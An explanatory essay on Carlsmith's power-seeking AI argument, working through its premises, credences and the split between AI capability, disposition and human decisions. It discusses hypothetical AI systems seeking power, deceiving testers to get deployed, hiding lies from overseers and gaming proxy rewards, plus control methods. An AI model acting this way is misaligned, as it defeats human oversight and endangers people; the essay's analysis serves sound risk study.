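# Sorting the premises of the power-seeking AI argument into claims about AI capability, AI disposition and human decisions

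## What does the six-premise argument about power-seeking AI say?

The power-seeking argument holds that advanced AI systems could permanently take control of the future away from humanity without anyone intending it. Some of its premises are wholly or partly about what companies, governments and other people will want to build and agree to use. Testing an AI system's behaviour is not enough to settle those premises.

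*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) set the argument out as six numbered premises and put a probability on each. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and made it public in April 2021. He was on a team that investigated the beliefs behind the organisation's choice of causes. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls an early summary of the hypotheses the team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The report addresses the last of these. According to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*, he now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude.

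Carlsmith uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, which is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith's report examines one way this could happen by 2070. He chose that date mostly to remind readers that they or their children should live to see whether the claims come true, and the main arguments don't depend on it. He puts less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden leap in AI capability, or on a single actor coming to dominate the world.

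In the six-premise argument, power means roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives, such as money, computing resources or influence over people. The argument focuses on power-seeking, among all the ways AI could go wrong, because a capable system that sought power would work against the people who wanted to stop it. A nuclear meltdown can do terrible damage, but the contamination isn't trying to spread. Harm from a system that doesn't seek power is easier to limit, because the system has only the power it started with and won't fight to keep it.

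### The systems in question

The argument concerns AI systems with three properties, which Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware).

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. Scientific research, hacking, military strategy and persuasion are examples.
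- Agentic planning: the system makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, counts as an agentic planner on this definition, but it has no strategic awareness because its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request need not be planning, since producing the text of a plan is different from choosing outputs in order to reach a goal. The definition does not require any particular internal algorithm, and a system counts as a planner if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well. Several smaller systems working together can also qualify, and the capability bar is lower than "superintelligence".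 Carlsmith concedes that the bar is imprecise and that he has erred towards including weaker systems, some of which might not be very threatening even in large numbers.

The report defines misaligned behaviour as unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. A system that tries to make money for its owner on the stock market but loses it by misjudging a share is incompetent, not misaligned. Carlsmith compares incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company. Some misaligned behaviour does not involve seeking power. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but the system is not trying to gain or keep control.

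"PS" stands for power-seeking. A system is fully PS-aligned if it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking on any input the laws of physics allow. It is practically PS-aligned if it does not do so on any input it will actually receive.

The argument uses the practical version, which depends partly on people. Designers can shape a system's objectives so that it behaves well on some range of inputs, but they or others then have to keep it within that range. A system that is practically PS-aligned in a closely guarded research role could become practically PS-misaligned once a customer connects it to a bank account.

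Carlsmith links misalignment in general to power-seeking through a hypothesis he calls instrumental convergence. If an APS system plans strategically in pursuit of problematic objectives, we should expect by default that it will seek power on at least some inputs, because power is useful for almost any objective. He treats this as an empirical claim with possible exceptions (training might produce planners that never consider power-seeking plans), and he lists it among the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. The hypothesis has no number of its own in the argument and affects it mainly through premise three.

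### The six premises

The table gives the premises in plain words, with the short names that the published reviews of the report use. All the premises concern the period up to 2070. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim being true, and each credence in the table is conditional on every premise above it being true.

| | Short name | Premise | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Timelines | Building APS systems will become possible and affordable. | 65% |
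| 2 | Incentives | There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% |
| 3 | Alignment difficulty | It will be much harder to build APS systems that would be practically PS-aligned in use than to build ones that would be practically PS-misaligned but still look attractive to deploy, at least superficially. | 40% |
| 4 | High-impact failures | Some deployed APS systems will meet inputs on which they seek power in misaligned ways, and together they will do more than a trillion dollars of damage. | 65% |
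| 5 | Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking will grow, in aggregate, until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity. | 40% |
| 6 | Catastrophe | That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. | 95% |

Carlsmith barely defends the first figure. It is his own forecast, informed by Open Philanthropy's other investigations and by expert opinion as of early 2021, and he invites readers to substitute their own.

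Carlsmith gives the Incentives premise 80% mainly because many of the things people want done seem to call for planning with a broad picture of the world. He uses "incentives" loosely. If people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make a table is out of flammable wood, then on his usage there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every buyer would be just as happy with a fireproof one. So the premise can be true even if nobody wants an APS system as such. The remaining 20% is mostly for the possibility that collections of specialised systems, which don't add up to an APS system, will do the work well enough.

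Premise three compares the difficulty of building practically PS-aligned systems with the difficulty of building misaligned systems that are still attractive to deploy. Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, especially if developers keep using methods that search for systems with good measurable behaviour but give little direct control over objectives. He is much less sure that practical PS-alignment will be, because training hard against observable power-seeking might help a lot and ordinary testing should expose many problems. A system that misbehaves openly is not attractive to deploy, so the worrying systems are those that do well in testing, either because they are deceiving their testers or because the inputs that would trigger power-seeking don't come up until later.

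The trillion dollars of damage in premise four is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He has doubts about this premise because warning shots (early, containable cases of misaligned power-seeking) may have alerted people by then, the systems may have limited capabilities or short time horizons, and everyone involved has strong reasons to avoid a mistake of this size. On premise five, he stresses that a trillion dollars of damage is far from a total loss of human control, but he also thinks a world that had already suffered that much damage would be in serious trouble.

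He spends the least effort on premise six. He writes that sharing power with AI systems might eventually be right, but that people should choose it knowingly and not have it forced on them. His 95% for this premise does not reflect a view that humans are entitled to keep power over AI systems forever.

### Multiplying the premises

The probability that two claims are both true equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Extend that to six claims and the calculation is:

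0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The product is about 5%. On these numbers, there is a 52% chance that APS systems become feasible and that strong incentives to build them exist, a 21% chance that the first three premises all hold, and roughly a 14% chance that the trillion dollars of damage also occurs. Adding the disempowerment premise lowers the figure to 5.4%, and the last premise barely changes it.

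Because the credences are conditional, readers can't treat a single number from the list as a general opinion. The 40% on premise three is Carlsmith's credence given that APS systems are feasible and that people have strong reasons to build them. Someone who thinks alignment is 40% likely to be hard across all possible futures has a different view, even though the number matches. To assign a credence to premise five, a reader has to imagine a world in which misaligned systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then judge how well that world would cope.

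Carlsmith acknowledges three weaknesses in this method. People may not fully update on the earlier premises when they estimate the later ones, and so treat the premises as more independent than they are. Anyone reluctant to assign very high probabilities will get a lower answer by adding steps. And the conclusion could come true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity without any strong incentive, or a system might escape from testing without anyone deciding to deploy it. Because of this third weakness, he regards the product as a lower bound and would add perhaps a percentage point or two. In his own file of the text, Carlsmith reports that the answer ranged from about 0.1% to about 40% when he tried low and high values for the premises.

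In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. The note gives no new credences for the individual premises, so readers can't tell from it what changed his mind. A large shift of opinion about alignment, taking premise three from 40% to 80%, would be enough to double the product. So would slightly more pessimism about each of the first five premises, with each credence rising by about 15% of its value (Timelines from 65% to 75%, for example, and premises three and five from 40% to 46%).

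In November 2025, Carlsmith wrote that the systems being developed by Anthropic and its competitors could end humanity's whole future, and he called the probability of this "double-digit". This is consistent with the 2022 figure but doesn't update the same calculation, because he attached no date to the probability and did not go through the six premises.

### Where deployment comes in

Carlsmith's report devotes a full section to deployment, which he defines as the point where a system leaves development and testing and gains real-world influence, even if only through people who follow its instructions. He begins by noting that people won't necessarily use a technology unsafely just because it is hard to make safe. If engineers had never learned to build planes that reliably stay in the air, people would probably fly very little rather than crash constantly. The argument therefore also needs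 the claim that someone will deploy a practically PS-misaligned APS system. This claim is not one of the six premises.

The Incentives premise doesn't establish that anyone will actually build or deploy APS systems, because people can have a strong incentive to do something and still not do it. Its wording also varies within Carlsmith's report. The list at the front refers to incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but the version to which Carlsmith assigns 80% refers only to incentives to "build" them.

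The claim that someone will deploy a misaligned system is split between premises three and four. Premise three is that practically PS-misaligned systems will be much easier to build than aligned ones and will look attractive to deploy. This could be true even if nobody deployed one. Premise four begins with "some deployed APS systems", so it can be true only if somebody has. Neither premise states the decision to deploy separately, so its probability is included in the 65% for premise four.

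Premise four combines two claims: that someone deploys a practically PS-misaligned APS system, and that the power-seeking that follows does more than a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith gives no separate probabilities for these, but if both together have a probability of 65%, deployment alone must have a probability of at least 65%. A reader who puts deployment at 90% would need to put the chance of that much damage, given deployment, at about 72%, while a reader who puts deployment at 70% would need about 93%. Both readers would give premise four the same 65%, but they would disagree quite a lot about how careful developers will be and how much harm misaligned systems would do once in use.

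Much of Carlsmith's commentary on his 65% estimate is about deployment. He expects less responsible actors to start using APS systems despite the risk, and others to feel pressure to follow so they aren't left behind. He is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change as a comparison.

### The three-premise version

To check whether the number of steps was distorting his answer, Carlsmith restated the argument in an appendix with three premises:

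1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems: 65%.
2. Practically PS-aligned systems will be much harder to build than practically PS-misaligned ones that are superficially attractive to deploy, given the first premise: 35%.
3. Deployed, practically PS-misaligned systems will disempower humans on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe, given the first two: 20%.

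The product is 4.6%, which he rounds to 5%. (Strictly, it ought to come out slightly above the six-premise figure, because it also counts catastrophes in worlds without strong incentives. With numbers this rough, the gap means little.)

The shorter version of the argument has no separate Incentives premise, but incentives still affect the result. Carlsmith lowers the probability of Alignment difficulty from 40% to 35%, explaining in a footnote that the shorter version no longer assumes strong incentives, without which fewer systems would count as superficially attractive to deploy. If strong incentives have an 80% chance and the premise is 40% likely when they exist, then an overall figure of 35% implies that it is only about 15% likely when they don't. So a premise that appears to be about engineering safe AI becomes less than half as likely when people have less reason to want the systems.

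Deployment has also moved to the third line, along with the damage, the spread of that damage to all of humanity, and the judgement that the outcome is a catastrophe. Together they get a single credence of 20%.

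## Why are claims about developers mistaken for claims about what AI wants?

Discussions of AI takeover often come down to whether an AI system could overpower humanity and whether it would try. People must build and use the system before it can overpower anyone, but a reader who sorts every claim under "could" or "would" has no place for claims about whether they will. The Incentives premise is the most likely to be misclassified. It is about people's reasons for building APS systems, but it is easy to read as a claim about what AI systems want because it mentions incentives and comes just before a premise about AI objectives.

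### Bostrom's two kinds of control

The chapter on control in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is an influential source of the two-way split. Bostrom imagines a project that is about to create a machine far more intelligent than any human, and he divides the methods for keeping it from doing harm into two classes. Capability control limits what the system can do, for instance by cutting it off from the internet or shutting it down when a test detects dangerous activity. Motivation selection shapes what the system wants to do, for instance by giving it the goal of working only on a small scale and in a narrow setting.

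The pair is appealing because a takeover needs both ability and motive, so removing either one should prevent it. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)*, says roughly that in one class the system can't threaten people whatever its motivations are, and in the other its motivations are harmless.

In *Superintelligence 13*, an online reading group on the book discussed whether there could be any other kind of solution. One participant argued that an agent acts because it has a goal and has worked out that the action will achieve it, so changing what it does requires changing either the goal or the reasoning. The participant suggested that people could instead make something very capable that isn't like an agent. Another commenter added that you could also change the world so that different actions achieve the goal. These are all ways of shaping a system that somebody has decided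 to build, and they leave out the choice not to build it. A political scientist in the same discussion objected that people often wrote "we" and "us" as though everyone who builds AI would behave in similar, benign ways, when real politics includes rival states and competing security agencies even within one country.

Before Bostrom introduces capability control and motivation selection, he describes two principal-agent problems, the economists' term for the difficulty of getting one party to act in another's interest. The first is between the project's sponsor and the developers, who might be disloyal or careless. He thinks ordinary management can deal with this through background checks, monitoring and audits, though he warns that a project in a close race may skimp on them. The second is between the project and the machine. Capability control and motivation selection address this second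 problem, so a reader who remembers only those two terms will overlook what Bostrom says about the developers.

Even the half about humans is narrower than the Incentives premise. It is about whether developers will serve their sponsor faithfully, but a perfectly loyal team could still build a dangerous system because the sponsor asked for one.

### How the mistake happens

A reader who sorts premises only into what AI can do and what AI wants will put the Incentives premise under what AI wants, because premise one already grants that the systems are feasible. The reader may then look for evidence in the wrong place. For example, a laboratory finding that current models show no interest in power would seem to count against the premise, but it wouldn't weaken companies' reasons for building a useful planner. It might even strengthen them, since a well-behaved system is easier to sell. A reader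 could also make the reverse mistake and take heavy investment in AI agents, which is evidence that people want agents, as direct evidence that the agents will want power.

Sorting the premises only into capability and disposition makes this mistake easy, but no particular author states that two-way split as their view, and several published versions of the argument treat people's choices separately. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, organise the case around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why people would develop and deploy such systems anyway. Their answers to the last question are that some people won't take the danger seriously, that companies and governments will compete, and that a system may look safe in development and become dangerous only in use. The possibility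 that a system is deceptive is a point about AI behaviour, but it helps explain a decision that people make.

Fenwick and Qureshi (2025) do something similar in *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, an article for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. After arguing that AI systems may be inclined to disempower humanity, they ask whether the systems could succeed and why humans would create them given the risks, and they answer each question under its own heading.

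Listing a claim about people separately doesn't guarantee that it gets much attention. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reproduces all six of Carlsmith's premises, but his one-line summary of the argument is that artificial agents with many different goals "will be motivated to seek power". He goes on to mention ways of resisting five of the premises, and Incentives is the one he leaves out. (His own target is instrumental convergence.)

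Thorstad also reconstructs a supporting argument that begins with the premise "Humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned artificial agents". This is a claim about what people will do, but he assesses it by asking how training can give AI systems the wrong goals, how bad those goals are likely to be, and how hard they are to detect. He gives very little scrutiny to the human conduct it predicts, and doesn't ask here whether developers with doubts about a system would hold it back. He doesn't make the mistake described above, because he never calls the premise a claim about AI motivation, and the difficulty of detecting bad goals does affect what people will deploy.

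### Whose incentives?

The word "incentives" adds to the confusion because Carlsmith uses it for both people and AI systems. He doesn't specify whose incentives he means when he writes that "there will be strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems." He clarifies this in his discussion of the premise, where he asks whether "relevant actors", meaning people and their institutions, will have strong incentives to develop these systems.

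Elsewhere in the same report, Carlsmith writes about the AI's incentives. His introduction states the instrumental convergence hypothesis in terms of an agent's "instrumental incentives to gain and maintain various types of power". Later, when discussing how people might control an imperfectly aligned system, he compares it to a contractor called Bob. Each man wants money for himself, but Carlsmith can still hire Bob. He pays Bob for the work, doesn't give him access to the company bank account, and relies on law and social pressure to make stealing unattractive. Keeping Bob away from the account limits his options, while the threat of punishment changes his incentives. An AI system might likewise be able to lie but refrain because it expects to be caught.

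In the subsection just before the one about Bob, Carlsmith warns of strong incentives to scale up the capabilities of the most advanced systems. He means incentives for developers there, but the word "incentives" changes meaning in the next subsection, and he doesn't point this out.

Bostrom's "incentive methods" are also about the AI's incentives. In one, designers build a system to want secret sequences of numbers, which its operators hand out one at a time. The first is worth 99% of all the value the system could get, the second is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. If cooperating carries less than a 1% risk of losing the next sequence and rebelling carries at least a 2% risk, the system does better by cooperating. Bostrom classifies incentive methods as capability control, but this one leaves the system just as able to rebel and works only if its designers have given it the right desire.

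Carlsmith's 2025 essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* describes three sets of conditions for an AI system to "go rogue" and uses the word "incentive" in the name of one of them. Going rogue means, roughly, seeking power in problematic ways that nobody intended.

- Agency prerequisites: the system can search for plans and choose between them, its behaviour in the case at hand comes from this kind of planning, it sticks to a plan for long enough to carry it out, and the plans it considers include going rogue.
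- Motivation prerequisites: the system cares at least a little about causing certain outcomes in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it. A system that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help.
- Incentive prerequisites: the system's options and motivations combine to make going rogue the better choice overall, from its own point of view.

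Carlsmith spends most of his time on the incentive prerequisites, which he thinks earlier work, including some of his own, left too vague. A system may have some reason to seek power but better reasons not to. He gives the example of an employee tempted to steal from her company by hacking its payment system. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she will have about $10 million but will have to live abroad under a false identity. She would also have to lie and steal, which she may dislike. If she fails, she might just not get in, or the police might catch her. Her alternative is to keep doing her job.

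He names four things that bear on her choice. Her ambition is how much she wants the money, given the life she would have to lead afterwards. Her inhibition is how much she dislikes what she would have to do to get it. Her failure aversion is how much she wants to avoid trying and failing, and her satisfaction is how happy she is with the job. Carlsmith doesn't give a formula, but a rough version of his framework is that she steals if

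p × (ambition − inhibition) − (1 − p) × failure aversion > satisfaction

where p is her estimate of the chance of success. To see how this works, take some invented values: 10 for ambition, 4 for inhibition, 8 for failure aversion and 1 for satisfaction. At a 50% chance of success the left side is 3 − 4 = −1, so she keeps her job. At an 80% chance it is 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2, so she steals. Nothing about her values has changed.

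The employee's calculation begins after the company has hired her, so it doesn't include whether the company should have done so. Likewise, all three sets of prerequisites describe the AI system and its situation, and they leave open whether anyone will build it. A design that nobody ever chooses to build could satisfy all of them. The Incentives premise could also be true even if no APS system would ever have good reason to go rogue. The incentive prerequisites are therefore not a newer version of the Incentives premise, although they share a word.

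The essay uses claims about developers as evidence about AI. Carlsmith expects future systems to meet the agency and motivation prerequisites, or something close to them, by default. One of his main reasons is that companies are trying to build good assistants and employees, which have to plan well and care about results. He thinks systems could also acquire these properties without anyone intending it. He is much less sure about the incentive prerequisites. An earlier version, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), restates the classic argument for AI risk with an opening premise about the kind of AI that "we will be building". What people want to build can be good evidence of what AI systems will be like, so readers can easily remember the conclusion about AI and forget that it was partly supported by a claim about people.

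### An argument that names the people

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, set out a similar argument in which the premise called "Incentive" can't be misread in this way. Their premises, in short, are:

1. It is possible to build AI systems that are smarter than humans and have goals.
2. Such systems would be extremely effective at pursuing their goals.
3. There are natural pressures for them to seek power at humans' expense, unless safeguards or good goals prevent it.
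4. By default, neither the safeguards nor the good goals will be there.
5. "People will want to build" these systems "despite the risks".
6. Once people have built them, it will be extraordinarily difficult to stop them from gaining power.

Levinstein and Rushing's premise about incentives is about people, and it is more specific than Carlsmith's. He uses "incentives" loosely, so there can be incentives to build APS systems even if people would be just as happy with something safer. Levinstein and Rushing state that people will want APS systems and that the risks won't be enough to deter them.

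They also use "pressure" in both senses. In their third premise, "pressures" push AI systems towards power, and later in the paper economic "pressure" pushes firms to create systems that pursue goals well. This isn't confusing, because each sentence makes it clear whether AI systems or firms are under pressure.

Most of Levinstein and Rushing's paper is about the AI side of the argument, especially what "power" means. They think that a system with goals would try to put itself in a position to achieve them even if circumstances changed. They are much less sure that this would lead it to take control of resources that humans need. They give a 25% probability that an advanced system would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence. That figure isn't an estimate of how likely people are to build such a system.

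### Three kinds of claim, and a test

Separating claims about people from claims about AI motives requires three categories. The table defines each category and gives an example from Levinstein and Rushing.

| Kind of claim | What it is about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AI capability claim | What AI systems can do, alone or against opposition | Smarter-than-human systems would be extremely effective at pursuing their goals. |
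| AI disposition claim | What AI systems would do, given their objectives and the situations they meet | There are natural pressures for such systems to seek power unless safeguards or good goals prevent it. |
| Human decision claim | What developers, users, governments or other people will choose to build, deploy, restrict or correct | People will want to build such systems despite the risks. |

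The kind of claim a premise makes depends on what would have to change to make it false: what AI can do, what AI is disposed to do, or what people choose. Imagining a change in only one of these at a time makes it easier to tell which.

The example about effectiveness is an AI capability claim, because a change in the systems' abilities alone could make it false. If their plans kept failing, the claim would be false even if the systems had the same goals and developers were just as keen to build them.

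The example about power-seeking is an AI disposition claim, though it is slightly harder to classify because it mentions safeguards, which people install. The safeguards are only a condition, and the claim is about what a system would do without them. It would be false if capable systems with neither safeguards nor good goals did not seek power.

The claim about wanting to build these systems would be false if people found the risk unacceptable and settled for less powerful tools, even if the systems would be exactly as capable and dangerous as Levinstein and Rushing suppose. Wanting to build something falls short of choosing to build it, but the claim belongs with those about human decisions because only facts about people could make it false.

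Some premises are mixed, meaning that they are true only if claims of more than one kind are true. Thorstad's premise about humanity developing and deploying misaligned agents would be false if training reliably gave AI systems acceptable goals. It would also be false if training often went wrong but developers noticed and kept the bad systems out of use. Two critics who agree on nothing else could each refute it, one with evidence about how AI systems turn out and the other with evidence about how companies behave.

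## Which kind of claim does each premise make?

Alignment difficulty, High-impact failures and Disempowerment each combine more than one kind of claim. Timelines is mainly about AI capability, and Incentives is mainly about human decisions. Catastrophe is a claim about value, so it fits none of the three kinds.

The best guide to sorting the premises is the part of Carlsmith's report where he assigns credences to them, because he usually explains there how a premise could be false. This guide is incomplete, since he writes down only the doubts he takes seriously, and a premise can also depend on things he takes for granted.

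### Timelines

Premise one is mainly a claim about AI capability, because it would be false if nobody could make a machine with the abilities of an APS system by 2070. Thorstad reads it this way too. He mentions technological objections to it, about whether anyone could build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity so soon. An APS system has objectives by definition, but the premise doesn't specify what they are, and they could be good.

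The evidence that Carlsmith lists for this premise, all from 2021 or earlier, is about when AI will reach some level of ability. Ajeya Cotra's model for Open Philanthropy gave a probability of more than 65% that "transformative AI" would arrive by 2070. Experts asked in 2017 gave a median probability of over 30% or over 50%, depending on how the question was worded, that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2066. They gave only 3% or 10% for the "full automation of labor" by the same date. Carlsmith warns against putting much weight on such inconsistent answers.

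The words "financially feasible" make premise one depend partly on human decisions. The cost of a system depends partly on the price of computer chips, which depends on how much companies have already invested in making them. Whether that cost is affordable depends on who is paying, because a government that treated the project like a war effort could afford things that a start-up couldn't. People could also stop the work. Carlsmith expects humans to become able to create agents that rival them "absent catastrophe, deliberate choice, or other disruption of scientific progress". If governments halted the research for forty years, premise one could be false even though there was no computing obstacle.

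Carlsmith barely develops this possibility. A reader who takes it seriously has to decide which premise's probability it should lower. Someone who lowers Timelines because they expect a worldwide ban on research, and then lowers High-impact failures because of the same ban, has counted the ban twice. The credence for High-impact failures applies only to worlds in which APS systems have become feasible, and in most of those the ban never came or didn't work.

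### Incentives

In Carlsmith's example of the flammable tables, the incentive to make them depends on the price of flammable wood as well as on people's demand for tables. If an inventor found a cheap fireproof wood, that incentive would disappear even though buyers' wishes had not changed.

People likewise want AI to get certain work done. Carlsmith assumes from the start that there will be strong incentives to automate advanced capabilities in general. He then asks whether the systems that automate them will be agentic planners with strategic awareness. So he assumes the part of the premise about what people want, and nearly all of his argument is for the technical part, for which he offers three grounds.

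Carlsmith relies most on the usefulness of APS systems. Selling a product, running an experiment or winning a war involves choosing actions by their likely effects, often in unfamiliar conditions that leave little room for trial and error. A system that couldn't do this would be of limited help. Strategic awareness is also useful because it is close to a basic ability to understand what is going on and to deal with other people. He says he would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

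He also points to the available techniques. Even if a task needs no planning, the most efficient way to automate it could be to train a general-purpose agent with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it. This seems especially likely for tasks with little training data. Some existing methods, such as training on huge quantities of internet text, also make it hard to keep a system ignorant of its situation.

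Finally, planning and strategic awareness might be byproducts of sophistication. Training a system hard enough to predict text could produce one that makes plans internally, and its engineers might be unable to tell. Simple systems that interact in complicated ways could also start to behave like an agent, even if nobody designed them to.

Only the argument from usefulness matches what most people would mean by an incentive to build something. In the byproduct case, a company wanted a text predictor and got a planner. As Carlsmith uses the term, there was still an incentive to build APS systems, just as there was an incentive to make flammable tables. This makes the premise harder to refute than it looks, because a critic would have to show both that companies would rather not have autonomous planners and that they can get what they want without them.

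Carlsmith's 20% doubt is mostly about whether specialised systems, or neural networks that don't plan in the relevant sense, could do the tasks that seem to require planning. He thinks people have often been wrong when they argued that AI will need a certain ability for a task because humans use it.

But dividing the work among specialised systems avoids the problem only if the systems don't together form a planner. He imagines automating a chief executive's long-term planning with several AI systems. One generates plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another predicts whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical, and another breaks them into sub-tasks. None of these systems individually aims to maximise the company's earnings, but together they plan strategically for that goal and could count as an APS system.

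Earlier in the report, Carlsmith lists five reasons why an automated economy might rely on other kinds of system. Three are technical:

- Many tasks, such as translation, don't seem to require planning.
- Specialised systems have advantages, and may need less of it.
- The AI systems of 2021 lacked planning, strategic awareness or both, which might have been a clue about what would be valuable later. (This one has aged the worst.)

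The other two are about people. Developers might avoid APS systems because they are dangerous, or because they might deserve moral concern. Neither reason appears in his explanation of the 20%.

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) mentions a doubt about people. He writes that a critic could raise "financial or sociopolitical challenges" to Incentives by arguing that nobody with the means to build such systems will have strong reasons to do so. His 2026 paper does not include that sentence. This critic and one who expects specialised systems to be good enough could both lower the premise's probability from 80% to 50%, based on entirely different evidence.

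Incentives is therefore a claim about human decisions that rests on a claim about AI capability, because the reasons people will have depend on what AI systems without planning or strategic awareness can do.

### Alignment difficulty

Premise three combines claims about AI disposition, engineering and what people will find attractive to deploy. The disposition claim is that some of the APS systems people could build would seek power in unintended ways on inputs they would actually receive. The engineering claim is that building a system that avoids this is much harder than building one that doesn't. The claim about people is that the misaligned system would still look good enough to use, at least superficially.

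The engineering claim is hard to classify because it is about what people are able to do, and none of the three categories covers human ability as distinct from human choice. It fits best under AI disposition, since the most direct way to disprove it would be to develop a training method that reliably produced systems with acceptable objectives.

Carlsmith describes two main obstacles to finding one. The first is that developers often have to train a system on a proxy, something that usually goes along with what they want but isn't the same. In one experiment, developers rewarded an AI system for hitting green blocks along the course of a boat race, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

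The other obstacle would remain even if developers measured the right thing. Training selects for good performance, and many different objectives can produce it. Suppose developers reward a system for reaching the exit of a maze, and every exit in the training mazes has a green arrow beside it. The system may learn to look for green arrows rather than exits. If it does, it will go to the arrow in a new maze even when the exit is somewhere else.

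These obstacles explain how a system might come to have bad objectives, but not why it would seek power. For that, Carlsmith relies on instrumental convergence. Thorstad points out that people use this name for two claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, and that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue it. Only the second is about AI disposition. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

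Claims about possible AI systems can also leave out the people who choose which ones to build. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad discusses a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that every desirable reward function (the rule that scores an agent's behaviour) has many undesirable variants. He objects that the theorem assumes almost nothing about designers. The power-seeking argument needs a claim about the systems people will make, and designers don't pick reward functions at random. He accepts that picking the right one might still be hard, but says that this needs its own argument.

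Some of Carlsmith's doubts about premise three concern disposition, including his hope that training can remove much of the tendency to seek power. A misaligned system could look attractive by deceiving people, but he calls this "a fairly specific behavior". The system would have to care about getting deployed, stand to gain enough from it, and escape detection by people who were probably looking for deception.

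Other doubts are about people. Developers face public anger, regulation, legal liability and personal danger, all of which make an unproven system less attractive.

Human decisions affect whether a system counts as misaligned, because practical PS-alignment depends on which inputs its operators let it receive. Customer demand also affects how hard it is to build an aligned system. Systems with short-term objectives have less to gain from deceiving people or acquiring resources, so Carlsmith thinks developers might well make the problem easier by building only those. But people have long-term aims, and they will probably want AI systems that can run a factory or pursue a political goal over a long period.

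A reader could therefore lower Carlsmith's 40% for this premise to 20% because they think training works better than he feared. Another could reach 20% while believing that alignment is as hard as the most pessimistic engineers say, because they expect buyers and regulators to reject any system whose safety is in doubt.

### High-impact failures

Premise four is true only if claims of all three kinds are true. Somebody has to deploy the systems, the systems have to seek power in response to inputs they receive, and they have to be capable of causing more than a trillion dollars of damage.

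In the abstract of his report, Carlsmith shortens this to the claim that some misaligned systems "will seek power over humans in high-impact ways". Thorstad uses the same wording and labels the premise "Power-Seeking". The shortened version omits the word "deployed" and reads like a claim about AI disposition, but Carlsmith's reasons for doubting the premise are mostly about people.

His doubt about warning shots concerns human decisions, because the premise holds only if people respond to them badly. The doubt also depends on AI systems misbehaving early and visibly enough to give a warning.

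He mentions limited capabilities and short time horizons together, but while weak hacking skills, for example, would be a limit on capability, a short time horizon is a limit on disposition. A system that cares only about the next hour might be able to do enormous damage yet have little use for the power it would gain.

Market pressure, regulation, self-interest and concern for others all give people reasons to avoid such a damaging mistake, and all of them work through human decisions.

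His credence is as high as 65% because he worries about reckless actors and weak international coordination. These worries are also largely about people, so most of his reasons for and against premise four concern human decisions rather than AI motives.

His discussion of warning shots does include some technical worries. Developers might correct a system's behaviour without correcting its objectives. If they penalise it for lying, for example, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so warnings could become rarer while the danger grows. Even when everyone has seen the problem, some actors may go ahead because they think the risk is worth taking.

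### Splitting the 65%

Sorting the premises helps when dividing Carlsmith's 65% into parts. A system is practically PS-misaligned only if it would meet inputs on which it seeks power, so using the probability that someone deploys such a system as the first part would mix the decision to deploy with the behaviour that follows.

A weaker property, being less than fully PS-aligned, separates these claims. A system has this property if it would seek power in unintended ways on some possible input, even one it never receives. In his summary of the deployment problem, Carlsmith expects a strong temptation to deploy useful systems that would misbehave on some possible inputs. He thinks it will be hard to control which inputs they receive, and he treats what happens next as a further question.

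The probabilities below are invented for illustration. Each one assumes that the first three premises and any earlier rows are true.

| Part of premise four | Main kind of claim | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deploys APS systems that are less than fully PS-aligned. | Human decision | 0.90 |
| Some of them meet inputs on which they seek power. | AI disposition | 0.90 |
| They are able to do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and nobody stops them first. | AI capability, with some human decision | 0.80 |

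The product is 0.648. The first two rows multiply to 0.81, the probability that someone deploys a practically PS-misaligned system.

Two people could think Carlsmith is too pessimistic for different reasons. An optimist about regulation might halve the probability of deployment from 0.90 to 0.45 if governments had passed strict licensing laws and companies had held back profitable systems that they couldn't show to be safe. An optimist about training might leave deployment at 0.90 and halve the second probability instead, if developers had tested many systems in a wide range of realistic situations and found that the situations that trigger power-seeking are extremely rare in actual use.

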